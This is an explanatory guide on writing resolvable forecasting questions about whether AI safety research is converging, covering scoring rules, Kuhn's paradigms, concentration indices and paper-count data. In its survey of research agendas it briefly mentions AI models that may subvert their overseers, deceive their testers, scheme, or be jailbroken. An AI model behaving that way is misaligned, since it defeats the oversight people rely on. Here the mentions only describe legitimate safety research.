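# Writing resolvable forecasting questions about convergence of AI safety research methods

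## What a resolvable question is, and why convergence is hard to ask about

AI safety research is technical work that aims to keep AI systems from doing large, unintended harm. The people who do it and fund it disagree about whether the field is settling on a shared set of problems, methods and standards. This disagreement can go unresolved for years because "settling" has no agreed meaning and nobody has set a date for judging it. Forecasters handle such disagreements by rewriting the claim as a question with a checkable answer, assigning probabilities to the possible answers, and waiting for the outcome.

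A resolvable question is a question about the future whose answer someone can determine at a stated time by a stated procedure. Its resolution criteria are the written rules that link observations to answers. The resolver is the person, panel, platform or program that applies those rules. A simple example from the forecasting site Metaculus is whether Brent crude oil would top $140 a barrel before May 2022. The question has a quantity, a threshold and a date, and anyone with a price chart could resolve it.

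Most questions people care about are not clearly resolvable. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* include a check called the clairvoyance test, credited to the political scientist Philip Tetlock. A question passes if a genuine clairvoyant could say definitively whether its criteria came true. "Will the US decline as a world power?" fails because a clairvoyant who had seen the whole century would still have to ask what counts as decline. Metaculus suggests replacing such a theme with several narrow questions, for example whether the US will lose first place in the International Monetary Fund's GDP rankings before 2050, and whether the dollar will lose its place as the leading reserve currency. Each covers part of what people mean by decline.

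Metaculus likens resolution criteria to a legal contract. If two people read them carefully and come away with different ideas of what the question asks, one of them will probably get a bad score through no fault of their own. The combined forecast also becomes hard to interpret, since it mixes answers to two different questions. When the criteria break down altogether, the resolver can annul the question, which means closing it without an answer so that no forecast earns a score. (Metaculus has two labels for this: "Ambiguous" when nobody can establish what happened, and "Annulled" when events overturned something the question assumed.)

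### Surveys, platforms and markets

To survey people for forecasts, someone sends the same questions to a chosen group and reports the spread of answers. The main advantage is control over who answers, which matters when only a few hundred people know the subject well. But many surveys ask for opinions, which can't be checked against an outcome. The results of an opinion survey can still resolve a forecasting question, such as "What share of researchers will agree with this statement in next year's survey?"

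Scored platforms collect probabilities and keep a record of how each forecaster did. On Metaculus, forecasters can revise their probability until the question closes. The site combines their forecasts into a "community prediction", a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. Only the site's administrators can resolve public questions, and Metaculus rejects any question that would take them more than about 15 minutes to resolve, unless it is important enough to deserve more effort.

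In a prediction market, people trade shares that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as the probability. Suppose a share pays $1 on Yes and costs $0.50. Someone who thinks the true chance is 60% expects to make $0.10 on each share, so they buy, and their buying pushes the price up. Manifold's *FAQ* uses this example, although Manifold runs on mana, a play currency that nobody can convert to cash. Unlike on Metaculus, the person who creates a market also resolves it. They may use their own judgment, and moderators step in only in exceptional cases.

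Manifold's launch post defended that choice by comparing the use of strict objective criteria to a drunk looking under the streetlights because the light is better there. Questions about convergence run this risk, since citation counts are easy to check but may not measure convergence. Letting the question's creator judge the outcome may capture convergence better, but traders are then partly forecasting the creator's judgment. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *Mantic Monday* lists "Will AI be misaligned?" among important questions that get less attention than bets on sport, and explains that some of these questions have long horizons, some are conditional, and some are hard to resolve. Questions about convergence have at least the first and last of these problems.

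### Why honest forecasts score best

One standard way for platforms to score a forecast is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where Yes counts as 1 and No as 0. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecast scores 0, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

The Brier score is a *proper* scoring rule, meaning that forecasters get the best score on average by reporting what they really believe. Take someone who believes an event has a 70% chance:

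- Reporting 70% gives an expected score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21.
- Reporting 90% gives an expected score of 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25, which is worse.

More generally, if the forecaster believes *p* and reports *q*, the expected score is (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). The second term does not depend on *q*, and the first is zero only when *q* equals *p*.

Not every sensible-looking rule achieves this. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of a rule where your score is the probability you gave to the correct outcome, and higher is better. If the question is whether a fair die will land on six, the honest answer of 17% earns 0.72 on average, while a dishonest 5% earns 0.80, so the rule rewards exaggeration. Metaculus uses scores based on the logarithm of the probability. These are also proper, but they penalize confident mistakes much more heavily. Moving from 99% to 99.9%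 raises your score by 0.009 if you are right and lowers it by 2.3 if you are wrong.

A proper scoring rule encourages forecasters to report their true beliefs only about the question as they understood it. If the resolver interprets the question differently, a sincere and well-informed forecast can still score terribly. Such a mismatch is quite likely when the question contains a word like "paradigm".

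### Kuhn's paradigms

The word comes from *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, a 1962 book by Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, he thought that a young science has competing schools with different procedures, theories and even metaphysics, which put much of their energy into arguing over fundamentals. Then one school solves a shared problem so impressively that people leave the others to join it. Researchers then use its solution as a model for finding new puzzles, solving them and judging the results. Kuhn called the steady puzzle-solving that follows "normal science", and it lasts until enough troublesome results pile up to cause a crisis.

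So on Kuhn's account a field converges because somebody achieves something. A committee report announcing agreement would not do it.

Critics complained almost at once that they could not tell what a paradigm was. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas S. Kuhn* recounts that the philosopher Margaret Masterman identified twenty-one senses of the word in Kuhn's book at a London colloquium in 1965. Kindi collects similar complaints in *Kuhn's Paradigms*, including a 1961 letter from James Conant, who had brought Kuhn into the history of science. Conant feared that people would dismiss Kuhn for using "paradigm" as "a magic verbal wand to explain everything". Kuhn replied in the second edition by separating two main senses. A paradigm can be an *exemplar*, a particular piece of work that others imitate, or what he called a "disciplinary matrix", the whole set of theories, values, instruments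 and techniques that a community shares.

The distinction between the two senses of "paradigm" helps a reader of Kuhn more than someone resolving a question. Neither sense comes with a test for how much of a field has to share a matrix before the field has one, or how different two research programmes have to be before they count as two. The objection that nobody has defined "paradigm" well enough to measure it still seems right, at least for settling a bet.

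The idea may also not fit AI safety at all. According to a Routledge guide to the book, Kuhn was describing the natural sciences and thought the social sciences did not follow the same pattern. AI safety is partly engineering, because its researchers want to produce a powerful AI system that is safe. Engineers can agree on a goal while using many methods side by side, so a mature version of the field might not have or need a single paradigm.

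### Where the field stands

The consultancy Arb Research makes a yearly map of technical AI safety. The third edition, *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025), covers the year to 30 November 2025 and sorts about 800 links into roughly 70 research agendas, or named lines of work with their own problems and methods. The main ones, grouping some together, are:

- Iterative alignment adjusts a model's outputs towards what its developers want, and is what the post-training teams at most AI companies do.
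- Interpretability is the study of a model's internals, to find out how it arrives at its outputs.
- Control research starts from the assumption that a model may be trying to subvert its overseers, and looks for ways to get useful work out of it anyway.
- Chain-of-thought monitoring means checking the reasoning that a model writes out for signs of deception or other misbehaviour.
- Model psychology deals with the values and personas of language models, and with surprises such as "emergent misalignment", where training on one narrow bad task makes a model behave badly in general.
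- Under the heading "make AI solve it", researchers use AI systems to supervise or explain other AI systems, for instance by having them debate.
- Safety by construction aims at systems that come with assurances, such as outputs that provably meet a formal specification.
- Theory includes agent foundations, the attempt to give mathematical definitions of things like agency and optimisation.
- Multi-agent work is about what happens when many AI systems and people interact.
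- Evaluations are tests of what a model can do and what it tends to do, including whether it will deceive its testers.

AI safety looks like a field with no shared paradigm if you count papers, but counting staff might show one approach well ahead of the others. Arb Research lists 44 outputs for sparse coding, a single branch of interpretability, and only 18 for iterative alignment during pretraining and post-training. Yet it loosely estimates that iterative alignment has more than 500 full-time staff, "in some sense".

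Arb Research's categories also change from year to year. It groups work into one agenda because of similar methods, similar aims, or "something sociological about leaders and collaborators", and the same paper can appear under several headings. For 2025 the team replaced its top-level division between "control" and "understanding" with one between "black-box" and "white-box" methods, and it warns that the categories are specific to that year. The review's website labels its list of core problems "noncanonical". The number of links in the review grew from about 200 in 2023 to 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025, but Arb attributes this both to searching harder and to growth in the field, so the rise is weak evidence of divergence.

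The review closes with a passage from the researcher Abram Demski, who describes a decade in which collaborators kept drifting apart, and then a spring when his usual circle seemed to have "arrived at a shared space". The passage shows how convergence feels to someone involved, but it is one person's impression of a small group, and another circle could have drifted apart that same year.

Researchers disagree more deeply about what the work is for. *Position* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026), a paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that "AI alignment" covers at least three ideals. Under *Task Reliability*, a system is aligned if it does what its developers intend. Under *Social Judiciousness*, it is misaligned if using it creates or worsens bad social trends, even when it works as its developers intended. *Takeover Avoidance* is about future systems that pursue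 harmful goals and are too capable for people to stop.

These ideals can conflict. Someone worried about misinformation wants language models to hallucinate, or make things up, less often. Someone worried about takeover may object that fixing hallucination makes a model more competent, and so more dangerous unless other safeguards come with the fix. If one intervention counts as progress on one ideal and a setback on another, the authors argue, no single ideal can unite them.

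The natural reply is that such clashes are rare in practice. Jha and colleagues concede that some projects, such as filtering training data, may serve several ideals at once. But they point out that even evaluations, which everybody seems to like, can test for very different things: an audit for self-replication says nothing about demographic bias. Anyone who believes the ideals are broadly complementary owes an argument, they say, and they have not found one in print. I.e. the burden is on the other side. This is reasonable, but they haven't shown that clashes are common either, and they leave the link between reducing hallucination and capabilities relevant to scheming as a question for future experiments. (Svarc also works at Arb Research, so the paper and the review are not entirely independent witnesses to a divided field.)

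Some evidence points the other way. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) is an attempt at a shared list of problems, with chapters on assessing risk and on building trustworthy systems. Five months earlier, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) had described a "lack of stable scientific consensus" in its area. Both could be right, since people can agree on which problems deserve work and still disagree about how to solve them.

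### The naive question

Suppose someone now asks: "Will AI safety research converge on one paradigm by 2030?" Most people in the field would have an opinion. But the question leaves nearly everything open:

- The field: Arb Research leaves out misuse, policy and security, while Jha and colleagues include work on social harms. Researchers on takeover could converge among themselves while the wider field stayed as divided as ever.
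- The paradigm: this might be an exemplar that everyone imitates or a full set of shared commitments. "Converge" is no clearer, since it could mean fewer approaches, shared standards or shared beliefs.
- The threshold: "one" could mean every researcher, two-thirds of them, or just more than any rival approach has. Any such cut-off also needs a measure of how concentrated the field is.
- The date: "by 2030" could mean before 1 January 2030 or by the end of that year. It's also unclear whether the field must still be united on that date, or only have been united at some point before it.
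- The judge: a Metaculus administrator would have about 15 minutes, and a Manifold creator would have their own judgment. One resolver could look at the 500 people working on iterative alignment and answer Yes, another could look at the 70 agendas and answer No, and nothing in the wording would show that either was wrong.

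## Turning convergence into a number

To repair the question about a single paradigm by 2030, its writer first has to choose a meaning for "converge". There are at least four, and each needs a different measurement:

- One agenda gains a dominant share. For instance, interpretability might come to account for half of all the work.
- Effort concentrates on fewer agendas. There needn't be a winner, only fewer lines of work that matter.
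- Rival agendas adopt the same standards. Researchers keep their separate approaches but run the same tests, or accept the same kind of result as a success.
- Researchers come to hold the same beliefs, for example about which risks are worst, whatever each of them works on.

A field can become more fragmented even as its largest agenda gains a larger share of the papers. Suppose a field has three agendas with 40%, 30% and 30% of the papers. Five years later, the largest has 45%, and the other two have split into five agendas with 11% each.

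Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a real case of the meanings separating. It trains a model on people's judgments of which of its answers are better. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a history of the field that draws on 323 dated events, describes RLHF as a safety direction that won and then dissolved into ordinary machine learning. Rival companies all fine-tune their models this way now, so they converged on a method. But people also stopped thinking of RLHF as a safety topic, and anyone tracking its share of safety research might have seen it shrink just as everybody adopted it. Meanwhile the number of safety organisations kept growing. The history counts 24 new ones in 2024, a record, even though money and attention were gathering around a few names. (Its author searched recent years more thoroughly than early ones, so part of that growth comes from the searching.)

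None of this establishes what researchers believe. Two people can both use RLHF even if only one of them expects it to keep working on far more capable systems.

### What each meaning needs fixed in advance

The thresholds in this table are only examples.

| Meaning | Population | Categories | Time window | Threshold | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agenda dominates | Papers, staff or money from a named source | A list of agendas | One full year | 50% for any agenda | The leader's share today |
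| Fewer agendas | Papers, staff or money from a named source | A list that stays the same throughout | Two full years to compare | Effective number of approaches down by a third | The effective number today, adjusted for the field's size |
| Shared standards | Rival groups, by name | The standard, and what counts as using it | Long enough for every group to publish | Four groups out of five | How many groups use it already |
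| Shared beliefs | The people to survey | The exact statement and answer options | Two rounds of one survey | 80% agree | The share who agree in the first round |

The choice of population can by itself determine the answer. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, describe alignment research as two largely parallel tracks, one on scheming and existential risk and the other on present harms and bias. The question writer has to specify whether the question covers one track or both. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which maps research trends, uses an even broader definition in *How we define AI safety tools*. It includes any research on making AI systems do their intended jobs with minimal side effects in real-world conditions.

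The time window matters because topics in AI come and go quickly. *Paper Espresso* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to label 13,388 papers from a Hugging Face feed where users vote for notable work. The median topic took eight months to reach its largest share of papers, then lost half of that share within a month. Many of these topics were small, so some of the drop is probably noise. Still, an agenda could pass 30% of papers in at least one month before 2030 much more easily than it could average 30% over all of 2029, and a brief spike is weak evidence that a field is settling down.

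Shared standards are harder to count than papers, but people have tried. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (Houssard, 2025) examined whether academic AI researchers were adopting industry practices. Using about 9,250 papers with linked code, Houssard compared how academic, industrial and mixed teams chose topics, how they divided their effort between papers and software, and how well they did. Academic and industrial practices still differed greatly, while those of mixed teams were closer to industry's. Houssard could test for convergence because the groups and practices were clearly defined. A question about safety standards would need equally clear definitions, perhaps five named laboratories and one named test.

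### The formulas

Dominance and concentration are both calculated from categories' shares of the total. If every paper (or person, or dollar) goes in exactly one category, the shares *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on add up to 1.

- The leading share is the largest *p*.
- The concentration index is *C* = *p*₁² + *p*₂² + … It equals the chance that two papers drawn at random, with the first put back before the second draw, belong to the same category. If one category holds everything, *C* = 1. If *k* categories have equal shares, *C* = 1/*k*. Economists call it the Herfindahl index and use it to measure how far a few firms control a market.
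- The effective number of approaches is *N* = 1/*C*. It gives the number of equal-sized approaches that would produce the same concentration.
- Shannon entropy is *E* = −(*p*₁ log₂ *p*₁ + *p*₂ log₂ *p*₂ + …), in bits. It measures how uncertain you would be about the category of a random paper. With *k* equal categories it comes to log₂ *k*, so 2 to the power *E* is another effective number.

In the made-up field above, the leading share rises from 40% to 45%, while the concentration index falls from 0.34 to 0.26 and the effective number rises from 2.9 to 3.8.

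Squaring a small share makes it tiny, so the concentration index mostly reflects the largest categories. Entropy gives small categories more weight. The index is therefore better for asking whether the biggest agendas are pulling ahead, and entropy for asking whether minority agendas are surviving.

### A worked example: conference papers

The data come from *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong. It covers all 55,794 papers that ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the main machine-learning conferences, accepted from 2019 onwards. The 2026 figures leave out NeurIPS.

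A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, classified each paper by its title and abstract as AI safety (meaning frontier risks and misalignment), truthfulness and reliability, ethics and fairness, or general capabilities. It put 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, in the safety class. It then assigned each of these to one of 17 subdomains and used a seven-point rubric to score how central safety was to the work. The tracker's developers revised the prompt several times and published it with the model's reasoning on every paper. They call the borders between safety and the neighbouring classes inherently fuzzy.

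The 17 totals give these shares:

| Subdomain | Papers | Share | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | 28.2% | 0.0796 |
| Alignment training | 457 | 19.6% | 0.0385 |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 | 12.8% | 0.0164 |
| Red-teaming | 286 | 12.3% | 0.0151 |
| Safeguards | 199 | 8.5% | 0.0073 |
| Scalable oversight | 164 | 7.0% | 0.0050 |
| The other eleven | 267 | 11.5% | 0.0020 in total |

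The last column adds up to a concentration index of 0.164, so the effective number of approaches is 6.1. Entropy is 3.0 bits, which corresponds to 8.0 equal approaches. The two figures differ largely because the eleven small subdomains contribute about 1% of the concentration index but 23% of the entropy. If a question specified only "the effective number", the resolver could defend either figure.

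The tracker also misses much safety research, which comes out as preprints, workshop papers and blog posts. It has just nine papers on control across all its years, while Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Black-box safety* section lists 22 for 2025 alone. The post presents its results as a picture of safety entering mainstream AI research, not of the whole safety field. Of the 954 safety papers from 2026 whose full text the builders could retrieve, only 150 had a verified link to a safety organisation or funder on their list, compared with five out of nine in 2019. The list and the search both miss some links, but a question resolved on this data would mostly be about work by people outside the dedicated safety organisations.

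### Changing the categories changes the leader

Adversarial robustness means making models withstand inputs designed to fool them. Red-teaming means attacking models to find their weaknesses, and safeguards are defences such as filters that block harmful requests. Someone could reasonably group all three into one agenda about attack and defence. The table shows the effect of merging the tracker's categories in this way while the papers stay the same.

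| Grouping | Largest category | Concentration index | Effective number | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 17 subdomains | Interpretability, 657 | 0.164 | 6.1 | 3.0 bits |
| Robustness and red-teaming merged | Interpretability, 657 | 0.195 | 5.1 | 2.7 bits |
| Robustness, red-teaming and safeguards merged | The merged group, 783 | 0.238 | 4.2 | 2.5 bits |

The two mergers reduce the effective number of approaches by almost a third and make a different agenda the largest. Merging categories with shares *a* and *b* replaces *a*² + *b*² with (*a* + *b*)², which adds 2*ab* to the index. Mergers can therefore only raise the index, and merging two large categories raises it most.

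Splitting has the opposite effect. If someone divided interpretability in half, alignment training would lead with its 457 papers. Splitting also has no natural stopping point. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* describes another database of nearly 4,000 papers labelled by a language model. One commenter there wanted adversarial robustness split into several kinds of jailbreak, meaning tricks that get a model to ignore its safety training.

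The effect is even larger in *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025*. Its sections on black-box safety, *White-box safety* and evaluations list 222, 202 and 183 papers. Treat each section as one approach and the effective number is 3.0, with black-box safety in front. Treat the 51 agendas inside them as separate approaches and it is 28.7, and the largest is a collection of red-teaming work with 57 papers. That collection belongs to evaluations, the smallest of the three sections. (These are shares of listings, not of distinct papers.)

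Some category problems are just clerical. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) ranks the topics of papers at five AI conferences by a score that combines volume and growth, and it lists "Large language model" first and "Large language models" second. Reinforcement learning has the highest volume, but the two language model topics combined would probably have more papers.

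While preparing its Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, Arb Research tried to generate categories automatically. According to the review's *Methodology*, the team had an AI system rebuild the taxonomy from the papers and also tried automated clustering, but neither worked very well. A question writer can instead attach a dated list of categories, with instructions for papers that fit two of them or none. The list will go out of date if the field invents something new, but forecasters will know which categories the question uses.

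### Comparing one year with another

The tracker's totals can't show whether research is converging, because they pool all the years. About three-quarters of the safety papers date from 2025 and 2026. Adversarial robustness was the largest area from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. Since the data for individual papers are public, a forecasting question could use the index for each calendar year.

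There is a trap in doing so, though. The tracker has 9 safety papers for 2019, 48 for 2022 and 999 for the first two conferences of 2026, and small samples look more concentrated than they are. If the true index is *C* and someone draws *n* papers at random, the index they can expect to calculate is

*C* + (1 − *C*)/*n*.

The extra term arises because the calculation includes the chance of drawing the same paper twice, and a paper always matches itself. If the index of the underlying mix had stayed at 0.164, the expected measured index would be 0.257 with 9 papers, 0.181 with 48 and 0.165 with 999. Someone who took these figures at face value would report that the field had gone from about four effective approaches to about six, when only the number of papers had changed.

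The simplest correction is to count only pairs of *different* papers. If category *i* has *n*ᵢ papers and there are *n* papers in total, the corrected figure is the sum of *n*ᵢ(*n*ᵢ − 1) over all categories, divided by *n*(*n* − 1). Another correction is to draw the same number of papers from every year. Neither correction makes a sample of nine papers informative, so a sensible question would also set a minimum sample size.

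### Earlier attempts to measure narrowing

The closest precedent is *A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2020). The researchers worried that the success of deep learning, which trains large neural networks on large datasets, was crowding out other ways of building AI. They took 1.84 million preprints, identified those about AI by their subject labels and vocabulary, and used a topic model, an algorithm that groups words that tend to occur together. It found 750 topics, and they dropped 193 as too generic or too hard to interpret.

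They then measured diversity in three ways. "Balance" used the concentration index and Shannon entropy. The Weitzman measure added up how different the topics were from one another, ignoring their size, so a field with one giant topic and a long tail of oddities could still score as highly diverse. The Rao-Stirling measure combined both ideas by multiplying the shares of each pair of topics by the distance *d*ᵢⱼ between them:

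*D* = sum over all pairs *i* ≠ *j* of *d*ᵢⱼ *p*ᵢ *p*ⱼ.

If every distance is 1, *D* is just 1 − *C*. If we treat adversarial robustness and red-teaming as practically the same thing, with a distance of 0, the tracker's papers give *D* = 0.805 whether or not we merge the two categories. Using *D* mostly replaces the argument about whether to merge categories with one about the distances between them. Klinger and colleagues based their distances on how often topics appeared in the same paper. The tracker gives each paper a single subdomain, so the distances would have to come from another source.

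Balance and Rao-Stirling diversity both rose strongly after 2012 and stagnated from 2017. Weitzman diversity grew earlier and then levelled off. The broad pattern held when the team changed the definition of AI research, swapped the topic model and sampled 1,000 papers from each year, and some versions showed a decline. These results suggest that AI research stopped broadening and may have begun to narrow.

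Klinger and colleagues also found that research involving companies was less diverse than other research on every measure, in equal samples of 1,000 papers. The difference is weaker when they compare 188 organisations and adjust for how much each one publishes. Only 5 of their 18 estimates of the company effect are more than two standard errors from zero, and some of the narrowest institutions were leading universities such as MIT and Stanford. The same analysis suggests that organisations were, if anything, becoming broader over time. The team points out that the whole field can still stagnate if the organisations all broaden into the same topics. A question about whether each laboratory is narrowing its agenda is therefore a poor substitute for one about the field.

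More recent data on AI research show less sign of narrowing. Du and colleagues found that the entropy of their monthly topic labels stayed at around 7.9 bits over 35 months, equivalent to about 240 equally common topics. They conclude that AI research is "broadening, not converging", but flat entropy is better evidence against convergence than for broadening. Individual months ranged from 6.9 to 8.6 bits, or roughly 120 to 390 equally common topics, so a question with a threshold inside that range could resolve because of one unusual month.

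The same papers also show strong convergence at another level of detail. Within reinforcement learning, about 25% of papers featured RLHF in mid-2024, and by early 2025 about 65% featured a newer training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization. The language model wrote its topic labels freely, so "VLMs" and "Vision-Language Models" counted as different topics. Once these variants were merged, five topics covered 56% of the papers.

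Measures based on wording can also mistake a shared format for a shared subject. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) compares the terminology of pairs of papers from each year between 2015 and 2025. By its measure, diversity stayed flat in physics and mathematics and fell in the health and life sciences, especially after 2022. Computer science papers also grew more alike as the discipline concentrated on deep learning and generative AI. But much of the similarity between papers came from their format, and biomedical research had been moving towards a common one, so the analysis filters out 105 stock phrases. In AI safety, a new convention for reporting evaluations could make papers seem closer in topic when only their format had converged.

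Citations show what researchers treat as important rather than what they work on. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, analysed 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. They argue that when too many papers appear at once, readers can't judge each new idea on its merits and fall back on work they already know. Attention is also split among the new ideas, so few spread through the whole field.

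The data fit this. In electrical and electronic engineering, the most-cited 1% of papers received 8.6% of citations when the field published about 10,000 papers a year, and 16.7% when it published 100,000. The share going to the less-cited half fell from 43.7% to slightly above 20%. Chu and Evans also compared each field's 50 most-cited papers with the next year's list. The predicted rank correlation between the lists, where 1 means the same order, was 0.25 for a field with 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 for one with 100,000.

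Other causes remain possible. Fields tend to grow as they age, although field size still had an effect after the study allowed for time. The fields studied are also very broad, and a small specialty within one of them might behave differently.

AI safety is still near the small end of this range, going by the tracker's 999 papers for 2026. If the pattern holds for the field, growth alone would make its most-cited papers harder to displace. A question about citation concentration could then resolve Yes because researchers had too much to read, even if no one had produced the kind of achievement that Kuhn thought would win over rival schools.

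## Questions resolved by counting papers and citations

Shares and concentration indices are calculated from a list of papers sorted into categories. To resolve a question that uses either measure, someone has to compile that list at the resolution date, and anyone else who follows the same rules should get the same list.

The RAND Forecasting Initiative (2020), a crowd-forecasting project that has since closed, posed a simple question of this kind. Forecasters predicted what percentage of new AI papers on arXiv, a public preprint repository, would be about computer vision.

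1. Choose the corpus, meaning the body of papers to search. Here it was everything on arXiv.
2. Define a match. A paper counted as AI if its authors had filed it under any of five subject labels: artificial intelligence, computer vision, computation and language, machine learning, or robotics.
3. Set the window, which ran from 1 July to 31 December 2020, inclusive.
4. Run the count. This had to wait until the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, received arXiv's data for December.
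5. Archive the result, so that people can check it later.

The 56 forecasters gave a 40% chance to a share between 30% and 33%, and a 37% chance to the next range up, which contained the actual share. The question is a good model for convergence questions because it concerns a share. But it relied on authors' own labels to determine which papers counted, and none of the five labels identifies a safety agenda. A question about interpretability or control needs another way to decide which papers count.

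Archiving matters because databases change. For a later question, the RAND Forecasting Initiative (2021) warned that its data vendor might revise past figures, and promised to save a new snapshot if the changes were more than trivial. Some databases are also closed to outsiders. ETO's *Documentation* explains that its merged corpus of academic papers contains licensed commercial data, so ETO can't publish the raw corpus and nobody else can rerun a count from scratch. ETO's *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates* reports that ETO paused updates to many of its tools around the end of 2024 while it changed the corpus's sources. A question due that winter might have had no fresh data.

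### The Metaculus series

The closest precedent in AI safety is a series of questions that began in December 2020 with Metaculus' *How many e-prints on AI Safety, Interpretability or Explainability will be published*. ("E-print" means preprint.) Later questions covered arXiv e-prints on the same subject over longer periods.

| Window | Forecasters | Community forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
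| 14 December 2020 to 14 June 2021 | 84 | 287 | 260 |
| 14 January 2021 to 14 January 2022 | 39 | 583 | 560 |
| 14 February 2021 to 14 February 2023 | 31 | 1,464 | 1,211 |
| 2021 through 2026 | 79 | 7,121 | Due 31 December 2026 |
| 14 February 2021 to 14 February 2031 | 51 | 14,500 | Due February 2031 |

The Metaculus community's forecasts for the first two windows were close. It missed the one-year total by 4%. Its median on the two-year question was 21% too high, and the outcome fell just inside its lower quartile of 1,184.

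In *AI Safety ∩ AI/DL Research*, an entry in a Metaculus essay contest, BellardiaLemonus examined the first two questions and six others that counted preprints on topics such as reinforcement learning. The median forecast was too high on all eight, and also on the two-year question, by between less than 1% and 21%. The nine questions' time windows overlap a lot, so this is weaker evidence of bias than nine independent misses would be. RAND's forecasters also greatly overestimated the number of AI papers for late 2021, giving a 1% probability to the range that proved correct. Yet on an earlier RAND Forecasting Initiative (2020) question about a single quarter, their mean forecast was off by 15 papers out of 10,808.

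The six-year question closed in February 2025 with a Metaculus estimate of 7,121 papers. Reaching that total would require an average of about 1,500 papers a year after February 2023, compared with roughly 650 in the year before. Forecasters were unsure, with quartiles of about 4,700 and 10,150 around the start of 2025. The estimate for the ten-year question was only about twice as high, although that question runs for four more years.

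The three terms in the title, "AI Safety", "interpretability" and "explainability", cover quite different work. A search for them would return a paper on explaining why a model turned down a loan application, whether or not it was motivated by AI safety, but would miss a paper on AI control that used none of the terms. BellardiaLemonus found that the exact phrase "AI Safety" returned only 67 arXiv results for 2000 to 2022, while the search for all three terms had returned 1,557 by the end of 2021. So the series was probably largely about interpretability and explainability, even though "AI Safety" comes first in the title.

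The count also depends on the database. The same exact phrase gave 55 results on OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research, and 265 on Google Scholar.

None of these counts can show convergence. Magnur and Kejriwal (2026) found an unprecedented surge in preprints under arXiv's artificial intelligence label between 2021 and 2025, and when a whole field grows like this, nearly every agenda in it grows too. Suppose interpretability goes from 300 papers out of 600 to 900 out of 2,700. Its count triples, but its share falls from a half to a third. To measure convergence, the Metaculus series would have needed a count for each agenda and a total to divide by.

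### Keyword search or a language model

Roytburg and Miller tested a keyword search before relying on it in their study of AI safety and ethics research. They compiled 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords from surveys of the two fields, then tried the lists on 225 papers they had labelled by hand, split evenly between safety, ethics and unrelated work. The safety list caught 90.67% of the safety papers, but had a false positive rate of 41.3%. The ethics list caught 80% of the ethics papers, with a false positive rate of 56%.

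Errors of this size can swamp a share. If a search catches a fraction *t* of the right papers and wrongly flags a fraction *f* of the others, a field whose true share is *p* appears to have a share of

*tp* + *f*(1 − *p*).

At the safety list's error rates, a field with 5% of all papers would appear to have 44%. The real run went better, with only 13% of the NeurIPS papers matching any keyword from either list, so many of the false positives in the test were probably ethics papers that happened to use safety vocabulary. Such false positives are still a serious problem when measuring the boundary between agendas, because agendas tend to share a vocabulary.

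To remove the false positives, Roytburg and Miller gave the title and abstract of each matching paper to a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The prompt defined both fields, with examples, and told the model to judge a paper by its main topic and not by its keywords. The model cut 11,831 papers to 6,442. Two people then checked 120 of its decisions, and the model agreed with one of them on 109 and with the other on 113. The two people agreed with each other on 111. (The paper reports this last figure as a Cohen's kappa of 0.925, a statistic that corrects for chance agreement, but 111 out of 120 is already 0.925, so it seems to be plain agreement.)

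So the model was about as consistent with each person as they were with each other. But the check can't reveal papers that the keywords missed, because the model never received them.

An older alternative is to train a classifier on papers that already have labels. Dunham, Melot and Murdick (2020) did this with arXiv's subject labels and reported F1 scores between 0.75 and 0.86 for areas such as natural language processing. An F1 score combines the share of flagged papers that belong to an area with the share of the area's papers that get flagged, and a perfect score is 1. CSET's *Identifying AI Research* recommends using the arXiv classifier on English text and keyword search on Chinese text. To train a classifier for safety agendas, someone would first have to label a few thousand papers by hand.

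Keyword search has one big advantage for forecasting: a list of words will work in exactly the same way in five years. (Researchers may have stopped using the words by then, of course.) A language model copes better with new vocabulary, but its developer may update or withdraw it before the question resolves. I would expect a language model to be the better choice for most questions about agendas, provided the writer fixes these things on the opening day:

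- The model's exact version and settings, including how many papers go into each request. Roytburg and Miller sent eight at a time, and a paper's neighbours might affect its label.
- The full prompt, with its definitions and examples, and any keyword list that comes before it.
- The text the model reads. Titles and abstracts are easy to get, but some papers reveal their link to safety only in the introduction.
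- The date of the corpus snapshot, and a promise to save a copy. Authors sometimes retitle papers between acceptance and publication.

### What conference proceedings leave out

Roytburg and Miller excluded preprints because they aren't peer-reviewed and because many later appear as conference papers and would be counted twice. Proceedings are convenient for a resolver because they are a closed list, but they are published late. The Roytburg and Miller dataset nominally runs to 2025 but lacks that year's NeurIPS and ICML papers, because the official anthologies didn't yet include them.

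The bigger gap is work that never goes to a conference. AI companies publish much of their safety research as technical reports or on their own websites, and work on some agendas appears largely on forums. Roytburg and Miller's bibliography includes posts from the Alignment Forum and Google Research's blog, which their data could not include. If control researchers started submitting their forum posts to conferences, control's share of the counted papers would rise without anyone doing more control research.

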